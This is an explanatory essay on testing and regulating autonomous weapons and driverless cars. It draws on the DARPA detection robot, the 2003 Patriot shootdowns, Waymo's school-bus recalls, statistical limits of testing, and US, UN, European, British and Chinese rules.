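A red team plays the opponent in a test and tries to make the machine fail. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, describes one case in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system's robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected.

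All eight Marines approached undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another held a fir tree in front of him. The software had learned to recognise people who were walking, and none of the Marines looked like that.

The robot missed all eight approaches. A robot that detected half of such approaches would miss all eight in only one test out of 256. Some Marines worked in pairs, so the attempts were not fully independent, but the result is still strong evidence that the robot could not protect a squad from people trying to evade it. A red team can show in a day that a failure is easy to cause, which is far less testing than the thousands of trials needed to show that one is rare.

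The exercise does not show how often real enemies would defeat the robot. The Marines had six days with it beforehand, and an enemy might have less time or much more. Scharre cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since then.

A red team's failure to defeat a machine is much weaker evidence. Suppose a team tries 20 tactics and none works. If those 20 were a random sample of everything the enemy might try, the testers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 14 percent of the enemy's tactics would work. But the team tries only the tactics its members think of, and the enemy will think of others.

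Even testing a random sample of tactics would not be very reassuring. If one tactic in 20 works, a team that tries 20 at random has a 36 percent chance of finding none that work. An enemy that tries 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one, and can then use it repeatedly.

### Missed fighters and mistaken attacks

Developers could train the robot to treat moving boxes and trees as people. This would cause some false alarms if the robot only raises an alarm, but it would endanger a child playing in a box if the robot can shoot.

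Bystanders face a greater danger when fighters imitate civilians. Suppose a weapon scores everyone on how much they resemble a fighter and attacks anyone who scores above a chosen threshold. There are 1,000 civilians and 100 fighters in the area. The civilians' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the fighters' scores follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The fighters then begin to dress and move like civilians, which lowers the centre of their curve to 2.

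| Fighters' behaviour | Weapon attacks above a score of | Fighters attacked, out of 100 | Civilians attacked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 3 | 84 | 1 |
| Imitating civilians | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Imitating civilians | 2 | 50 | 23 |
| Imitating civilians | 1 | 84 | 159 |

If the army leaves the setting at 3, the disguise protects most of the fighters and does not put civilians in any more danger. To attack as many fighters as before, the army has to lower the setting to 1, and the weapon then attacks more than 100 times as many civilians.

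Lowering the setting also makes the machine attack on much weaker evidence. At a score of 3, the fighters' curve is about 55 times as high as the civilians' curve, with or without the disguise. Since there are ten civilians for every fighter, a person with that score has about an 85 percent chance of being a fighter (odds of 55 to 10). At a score of 1, the disguised fighters' curve is only as high as the civilians' curve, so the chance is one in 11.

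A commander who was unwilling to attack below 85 percent certainty should therefore leave the setting alone and accept that most of the fighters will escape. Changing the setting cannot make the machine distinguish fighters from civilians again, though a better sensor could. The commander may still feel strong pressure to lower the setting, because fighters who escape can kill the commander's own soldiers, while the army may never learn that it attacked civilians.

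Test reports can easily hide this trade-off. A manufacturer could truthfully report that its weapon detects 84 percent of disguised fighters and attacks only one civilian in 1,000 by measuring the first figure at a setting of 1 and the second at a setting of 3. Testers need to measure both kinds of error at the same setting, with disguised opponents and civilians in the same scenes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

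The US Army faced a similar trade-off with its Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The Army had set up the system and trained its crews to stop heavy missile attacks, which made both quick to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The official reviews do not blame Iraqi deception for either loss.

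The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for that class were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend towards its base. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

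A correct reply to the Patriot's identification signal would have prevented the attack. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the operators knew little about other air traffic.

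According to the British inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the operators had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

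The second shootdown followed an attempt to make the system safer. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before a Patriot fired. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, describes what went wrong in April (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

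Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

### What tests of the Patriot had already found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called the Patriot's main job, missile defence, a "substantial success". It reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

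The rate of mistaken attacks by US Patriots looks high or low depending on the denominator. Two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistaken. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation even lower.

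With roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very accurate classifier would often have been wrong when it reported a missile. Suppose it recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. In a test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly flights, about one alarm in 4,000 would be false, but in Iraq about half would have been. Operators who had learned to trust the alarms in such a test would have been badly prepared for the war.

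Rarity only partly explains why the Army was unprepared, because its tests and exercises had already revealed important weaknesses. The Defense Science Board found that the main identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training.

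The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes but never tested this. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied". Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

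Testing the software and the crew separately would have missed this problem. A realistic test would have put an ordinary crew at the controls for long periods with heavy friendly traffic and introduced a false track without warning. The Defense Science Board recommended training with confusing situations and "unbriefed surprises".

The Army later improved its training and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But when it tested revised software a few years after the war, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 report. Ten years later he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. A test that follows a script the crew has practised may therefore produce a good score and miss the most important weakness.

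### Testing as opponents adapt

The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and AI programs look for a machine's weaknesses. Testers work out what each weakness could lead to, then repeat the process with different kinds of attack as they learn more. Because they cannot test everything before deployment, the department also wants red teams to keep trying to defeat machines already in service.

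The department warns that the testers' assumptions about an adversary may be wrong. Its guidance on adversarial testing also mainly covers whether the machine withstands attack and completes its mission. To protect bystanders, testers would have to include civilians in the same exercises and count mistaken attacks as well as enemy successes.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, suggests moving away from fixed lists of attacks that a machine must resist. It proposes measuring how quickly opponents can find a new way to defeat the machine and how quickly its developers can respond.

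The two speeds determine how much of the time the weapon is vulnerable. Suppose opponents need F days to find a flaw and developers need R days to fix it, after which the opponents start again. The weapon is vulnerable for this share of the time:

R / (F + R)

If opponents take 60 days and developers take 20, the weapon is vulnerable a quarter of the time. But suppose the developers must also show that each fix has not made the weapon more dangerous to civilians. Repeating the 30,000-encounter test described earlier, at 100 staged encounters a day, would add 300 days. The weapon would then be vulnerable for 320 days out of every 380, or 84 percent of the time.

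An army at war would face great pressure to skip that test. It could withdraw the weapon until testing was complete, or use it only where no civilians are present. If it does neither, each quick fix addresses a flaw the enemy knows about, but nobody has measured how the change affects civilians.

Porter and colleagues suggest a gradual approach, modelled on the training of doctors, for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. An army would first use only the machine's least risky abilities, under supervision. The machine would also record what it would have done if allowed to do more. An unarmed drone on a reconnaissance flight, for example, could record whom it would have attacked.

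Testing a drone that observes people but never fires would give realistic evidence about mistaken attacks without endangering those people, as long as somebody can later establish who they were. It would give less evidence about determined opponents, because fighters have little reason to disguise themselves from a weapon that never fires and may change their behaviour as soon as it does.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

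A weapon that makes the right decision in 95 percent of tests may be worse than one that does so in 80 percent, if the first weapon's tests were much easier. The Department of Defense acknowledges that requirements for autonomous machines do not describe ethical behaviour in enough detail to test it. There are also no established standards for testing whether a machine meets the department's AI principles, such as "responsible" and "equitable".

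DARPA's ASIMOV, a research programme unrelated to the Google DeepMind question set of the same name, aims to fill this gap by measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it. The programme does not develop weapons. Its researchers must build software that generates many variations of a scene, from easy to difficult. In its call for proposals, DARPA also asked for a systematic breakdown of the values involved and a prototype system for evaluating machines.

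An easy scene might show a tank alone in a desert. In a harder one, a bus full of passengers might stop beside the tank, and in an even harder one, the tank's crew might appear to be surrendering. If a weapon made the right decision in 99 percent of the easy scenes and 60 percent of the hardest, a commander would have good reason to keep it out of places where the hardest scenes are likely. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended framework to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

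DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. One team is from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). The defence company Saab leads another with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Keller describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme, so the work should be ending around now, but DARPA's programme page lists no results.

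Even if ASIMOV succeeded, it would not settle which values a machine should follow. DARPA treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. This is sensible for a military machine, but a weapon could adhere perfectly and still endanger civilians if the commander cared little about them.

A scale of ethical difficulty may also fail to predict which scenes a machine will get wrong. People find it hard to decide whether to fire near a bus but easy to notice two giggling Marines under a cardboard box, and DARPA's detection robot failed to detect the Marines. An opponent would look for more scenes that people find easy and the machine gets wrong.

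## Whether a test result still holds after an update or a move

When an army updates a weapon's software to keep up with its opponents, some of its test evidence no longer applies, because it tested the old software. Carmakers have the same problem even without an opponent, because they update the software in their cars and send the cars to new cities. They then have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

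A failure rate depends on both the machine and its surroundings. An update can change how often the machine fails in each kind of encounter, and a move can change how common each kind is. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the software version and conditions tested, and applying it more widely assumes that the differences do not matter.

### What one version can show before the next replaces it

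Waymo's total mileage rose from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 (a figure Jang cites) to 271.3 million six months later, an average of about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet needs about 69 weeks to drive the 275 million death-free miles calculated earlier. A version that engineers replace after four weeks has driven only about 16 million. If nobody dies in those miles, that result shows only that the version causes fewer than about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 17 times the human rate.

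Less serious harm is easier to track. At Waymo's rate up to June 2026, its cars would average about 11 injury crashes over 16 million miles, so a doubling would probably be noticeable. But they would average only 0.4 injury crashes involving a pedestrian. If an update doubled the rate of those crashes, there would still be a 44 percent chance of seeing none before the next version arrived.

The miles for each version are also spread across several cities. Jang treats every release as a sudden change in risk, and allows for a version doing well in one city and badly in another. Software trained mostly on Phoenix streets, for example, might do worse at San Francisco's closely spaced junctions.

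### The school buses in Atlanta and Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its flashing red lights or stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for school buses and then drive past them.

Waymo gave the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had not caused the problem until the release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could drive on because the software wrongly calculated that it was in the bus's way. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September.

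On September 22 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It thought similar incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

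Waymo's engineers found the fault that month. On October 30 the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule, and it updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17.

The school district in Austin, Texas, was counting violations with cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Waymo on November 20, lists 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed the district's buses since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. Five of those violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that the software update was in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars with the old software, since the update didn't reach every car until November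 17.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, and the company refused (The Texas Tribune, 2026). On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director saying that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations.

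One of the later violations had a different cause, and even a perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented it. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

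On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened the recall query mentioned earlier. Claims Journal reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

### Whether the repair worked

The cars drove much farther after the fix than before it, so the fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose they drove 18 million miles with the fault (nine weeks at 2 million miles a week) and then 60 million with the fix by early March (15 weeks at 4 million miles a week), and that the fault caused one illegal pass per million miles.

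| Effect of the fix | Illegal passes before | Illegal passes after | Share after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 60 | 77% |
| Prevents half | 18 | 30 | 63% |
| Prevents two thirds | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| Prevents nine tenths | 18 | 6 | 25% |

On these assumptions, if most of the incidents came after the fix, the repair was not nearly complete, but it could still have prevented two thirds of the violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a rate.

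The Austin count is also inconclusive. The district recorded another five violations in the eight weeks after its letter. If school was in session for five of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations, and five or fewer would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Four hours of testing in a parking lot could not verify the repair either. If each of the two cars met a bus every two minutes, they would complete 240 encounters. Even if they passed every one, the test would show only that the cars fail less than once in 80 parking-lot encounters. The original fault depended on predictions about surrounding traffic, and the January violation depended on a remote agent's answer.

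A long period without violations is much better evidence. To show that a rate of 1.5 violations a week has fallen by at least 90%, the district would need about 20 school weeks without one. Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, a period that may include about that many school weeks. If the claim is accurate and cameras still catch violations as reliably as before, the cars have improved a great deal. But Waymo had updated the software again by then, so the improvement would not show that the November fix worked.

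NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which version the car was running at each incident, and what related changes the company had made since March 2020. With those answers, the agency could calculate each version's failure rate per encounter.

Waymo's recall report states that the fault caused no collisions, and that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. This is some reassurance, but the report lists only 12 citations, and 12 passes without a collision show only that fewer than about 22 percent of such passes end in one. The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of 22 videos from Austin.

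Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, a little over 7,000 times a year in Austin. We can't tell from 24 Waymo violations and 7,000 human ones which drivers are worse without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. A school police official told The Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A robotaxi fleet repeats a mistake until its engineers change the software.

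### New cities, new weather and new wars

A move is hardest to assess when the new place presents situations that nobody tested. A car with an excellent record in Phoenix has not been tested on snow, and driving it more miles in Phoenix will not show how it handles snow.

The events behind Waymo's construction-zone recall show how a repair can fail to carry over. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it after updating the software in June.

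In November California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway*. Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from the problem and was still developing a remedy.

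A company can also limit its machines to the conditions its evidence covers. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its weather rules and maps the same day to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, while it worked on a permanent fix. Such a restriction is quick and needs little new testing of the driving software, but it works only if the company can predict where the danger will be.

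Armies have less control over where they go. Suppose developers train a drone to recognise military trucks in a war where only soldiers drive large green ones. In the next war, farmers drive them too. The drone recognises green trucks as accurately as before, but most of the trucks it attacks may now belong to farmers. Unarmed flights like those described earlier could reveal this, but only if people on the ground can tell whose trucks they are.

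### Machines that go on learning

Waymo's engineers learn from the fleet's mistakes and send every car the same new release, so the cars can share one test record. If each car adjusted its own software as it drove, there would soon be thousands of versions. A fleet of 3,900 cars that covers 4 million miles a week averages about 1,000 miles per car. At that pace, one car would need more than 5,000 years to cover 275 million miles.

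A machine that keeps learning after release can also learn unsafe behaviour that causes no accidents at first. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for fast deliveries. Whenever it fails to slow down, an experienced worker steps aside, so it learns to slow down less. It hits no one until a new employee doesn't move. The robot passed its tests before release, but its later behaviour depends on people who were not in those tests.

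The simplest way to prevent learning from invalidating test results is to switch it off after the tests. If a robot has to learn, for example to find its way around a new home, its makers can let it update only its map and keep the rules for stopping near people fixed. A separate speed limit or monitor that learning cannot alter would still apply, although a new map might lead the robot into places where that limit is too high.

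### Rerunning old tests and testing silently

For each new version, developers can rerun a stored library of scenarios to check whether it fails any that the old version passed. This is called regression testing. It takes few resources in simulation and is good at catching known faults that have returned.

Regression tests can miss new faults, even in familiar situations. The August release would have passed a school-bus scenario that ended once the car had stopped, because the fault appeared only after the stop. The overall score may improve despite new faults, for instance if an update prevents 30 failures beside parked cars but adds five beside school buses.

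In silent testing, often called shadow mode, the new version runs in a real car without controlling it. It receives the same sensor data as the old version, and engineers study the moments when the two would have acted differently. This could have exposed the school-bus fault without endangering anyone, since the old version would have waited while the new one issued a command to move. But a silent test in July would have included few school buses, because most American schools are closed then.

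Like the replayed recordings described earlier, silent testing does not show how other road users would have reacted to the new version's choices. It is therefore strong evidence about what a new version detects and would do next, but much weaker evidence about how a whole encounter would end.

### How much of the old record to keep

An assessor can also give partial credit for miles driven with earlier versions. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, the last 16 million with the current version. If the older miles count in full, the upper limit on the fleet's estimated death rate is about equal to the human rate. If each older mile counts as a tenth of a mile, the total falls to 42 million miles and the upper limit rises to about six and a half times the human rate.

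The result depends heavily on the credit chosen. Jang would set the credit by estimating how much crash rates have differed between versions and between cities. To forecast rates in new places such as Miami, Boston and Denver, the method gives more weight to cities with similar roads, land use and crash histories. But Jang had data from four cities, and calculates that it would take about 12 to detect the benefit of this similarity measure. A method that relies on crash reports would also have missed the school-bus fault, because none of the violations was a crash.

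A run of harmless updates is limited evidence about the next one. If a company's last 12 updates were all harmless, the earlier formula for a maker's past successes gives a 93 percent chance that the next update will be harmless too, but only a 52 percent chance that all of the next 12 will be.

### When a change needs fresh approval

Another proposal is to require fresh approval after a major change. For engineers, major changes usually include new sensors, a retrained recognition network, a new method of choosing actions, changes to the brakes or steering, and wider operating conditions, such as freeways or night driving. Map corrections, adjusted settings and changes to the passenger's screen usually count as minor.

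The size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the warehouse robot from earlier stops when its software is at least 50 percent confident that it sees a person. An engineer changes only that number, raising it to 60 percent to reduce false alarms. If the software's confidence is between 50 and 60 percent in 70 of the 100 encounters with crouching people, the robot's failures rise from 11 to 81 in 100,000.

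Parts of the software also affect one another. Waymo's August release changed the predictions, and the fault appeared in an older feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses. If a rule had required new tests only for the changed part, testers could have missed the fault. Engineers therefore trace which other parts use the changed part's output and retest those too. In learned software, this can mean retesting almost everything.

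Approving every release from scratch would be safer only if the old version were safe enough to keep using in the meantime. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix six days after deciding to release it. A regulator that insisted on months of new evidence would have had to take the cars off the road or leave the known fault in them. The regulator could instead approve an urgent fix quickly if the cars avoid the affected situation, such as school routes at pick-up time, until the new version has its own record there.

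## Who should run the tests, and what the rules require

A regulator can demand new evidence for an update only if the law gives it a say before release. In the United States, regulators usually have no such say. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA investigates if it later suspects a defect. In Europe, Britain and China, officials must approve a driverless car before its release. Armed forces mostly regulate themselves, since they buy and use autonomous weapons and also decide when the weapons are ready.

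| Rules | Who tests | What the maker must show before release | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for cars | The maker | The vehicle meets equipment standards | NHTSA and the public see crash reports, but the maker keeps its test results |
| UN regulation for driverless cars | The maker, with audits and checks by officials | The car drives at least as well as a competent and careful person | The approval authority |
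| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | The armed forces and their contractors | The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions | Pentagon officials, and Congress in part |

### Tesla's robotaxis in school zones

Companies have to report crashes, so the American system is good at finding the faults that cause them, but it can easily miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition, received on September 23, 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and included links to three videos. NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries.

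The allegation is still serious. Suppose a robotaxi is going 25 mph where the limit is 15 mph. With the same braking force, it would slow only to 20 mph in the distance it would need to stop from 15 mph.

NHTSA began reviewing the petition on October 9 and will start an investigation if it grants it. Three videos cannot show how often the cars speed in school zones, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many they have driven through. If Tesla keeps records of each car's speed and position, it could count the violations quickly. A regulator with a say before release could have asked for that count, or sent a car past a school sign on a test track.

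One real advantage of the American approach is that it produces evidence no test could. Waymo's cars were able to drive 271 million driverless miles because no federal rule required the company to prove their crash rate before deploying them.

### How the UN regulation combines audits and tests

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation was due to enter into force in late July. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also updated 90 older vehicle regulations to fit the new one.

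The rules come in two versions. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. These countries generally accept one another's approvals. The other, a "global technical regulation", also suits countries where makers certify their own vehicles. UN News (2026) lists the United States among the supporters, but American makers will not need anyone's approval unless the country changes its law.

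The regulation asks for several kinds of evidence because each has known weaknesses. For a car that has to pass parked vehicles near a school, they would work roughly like this:

- **Audit.** Officials examine the company's safety management system, meaning how it looks for hazards, controls software changes and responds to reports from the road.
- **Simulation.** The company runs thousands of versions of a child stepping out. It also has to show that the simulator is credible, for instance by comparing simulated braking distances with measured ones.
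- **Track tests.** A real car faces some of the same situations with a dummy.
- **Road tests.** The car drives in real traffic.
- **Monitoring.** After release, the company keeps collecting data and reports safety problems to the authority.

The company brings this evidence together in a safety case. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, divides driving into ordinary situations, such as keeping to a school-zone limit, critical situations, such as a child running into the road, and failures, such as a broken camera. The guidance also covers which events a company must report after release.

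The regulation contains few fixed pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the regulation does not prescribe a single performance figure. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

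That makes it hard to cheat the rules by training a car for a known test. But two authorities could reach opposite verdicts on the same safety case, and a lenient one could let a weak system into every country that accepts its approvals. Auditors could also approve reports without reading them, as the Nimrod's independent adviser did. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the regulations but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

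### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has had its own approval rules for driverless systems since 2022. They originally limited each maker to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, a form of staged deployment. Unlike the UN regulation, they suggest a numerical safety target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a maker may justify a different measure.

Under the zero-failure formula, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that rate. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night would take 34 years. Makers can't do that before release, so in practice they have to argue for safety from simulation, design and experience with similar systems.

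Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving before it can legally drive itself. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives. The act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, which matters because the company holds nearly all the data. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

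China began a pilot programme for self-driving vehicles in 2023. Ministries confirm a maker's plan for tests and safety assessment before the maker carries it out, and a model that is then approved may drive only in set areas. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions, with a person ready to take over.

### What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires

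The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that they do the intended job. Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary's countermeasures.

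The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. After a change to the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work.

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defence may waive these reviews for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The defence act for 2026 includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

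The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks and no minimum number of trials. A weapon could satisfy the directive after 300 staged encounters with civilians or after 30,000, if the reviewers accepted the evidence.

### The dispute over what counts as autonomous

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, essentially the one given earlier, determines which weapons get the senior review. At least one 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress uses the same definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours an update over a complete rewrite.

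People disagree about which weapons the definition should cover. Suppose software marks 40 people as fighters and an operator approves each one after looking at a blurred image for two seconds. The operator has formally selected the targets, so the weapon needs no senior review. But if the software has marked a farmer, the operator is unlikely to notice. A broader definition would cover this weapon, but it might also cover homing missiles that armies have used for decades.

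A bill that three House members introduced in July 2026 avoids the problem by covering AI-enabled weapons as well as autonomous ones. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This check is valuable because such a source is less likely to share the software's mistakes. The bill exempts missile defence.

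### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate's armed services committee added rules for autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would turn the directive's review process into law and make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

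The committee would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In a near miss, a drone might select an ambulance as a target before an operator stops it. Near misses are much more common than deaths, and without a repository one unit may never hear about those in another.

Reviewers could calculate a failure rate from those reports only if they knew how many ambulances the drones had encountered. The committee's text would also require weapons to keep records of target selection, which could provide some of that information. This requirement would help little with a weapon like the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which could not send records back.

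Much of the text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's detailed testing provisions would require analysis of unexpected behaviour, new tests whenever a change gives the weapon a new operating state, and monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for more tests.

It also leaves several gaps:

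- A verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". If developers retrain a weapon every four weeks, it would go through 39 versions in that time. The rule on retesting would have to catch any dangerous change among them.
- An official could temporarily waive an updated legal review for a weapon in use in a real conflict, which is when an outdated review could do the most harm.
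- The bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks by hitting objects such as missiles. A Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit that description, and Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

*Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) defines "levels of human judgment" by the risk a weapon poses if it fails. Level 1 is for little risk, and Level 2 is for moderate to high risk. Despite their name, the levels don't tell an operator how much judgment to exercise. The committee kept them and added that operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

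### The defence bill in December 2026

The committee's rules are not yet law. The full Senate did not take up the draft in July, when its leaders withdrew a motion to debate it (BillTrack50, 2026). Negotiators worked from that draft and the House-passed version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on December 8. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the chambers still disagree on some points. It is too early to count on either the review rules or the incident repository.

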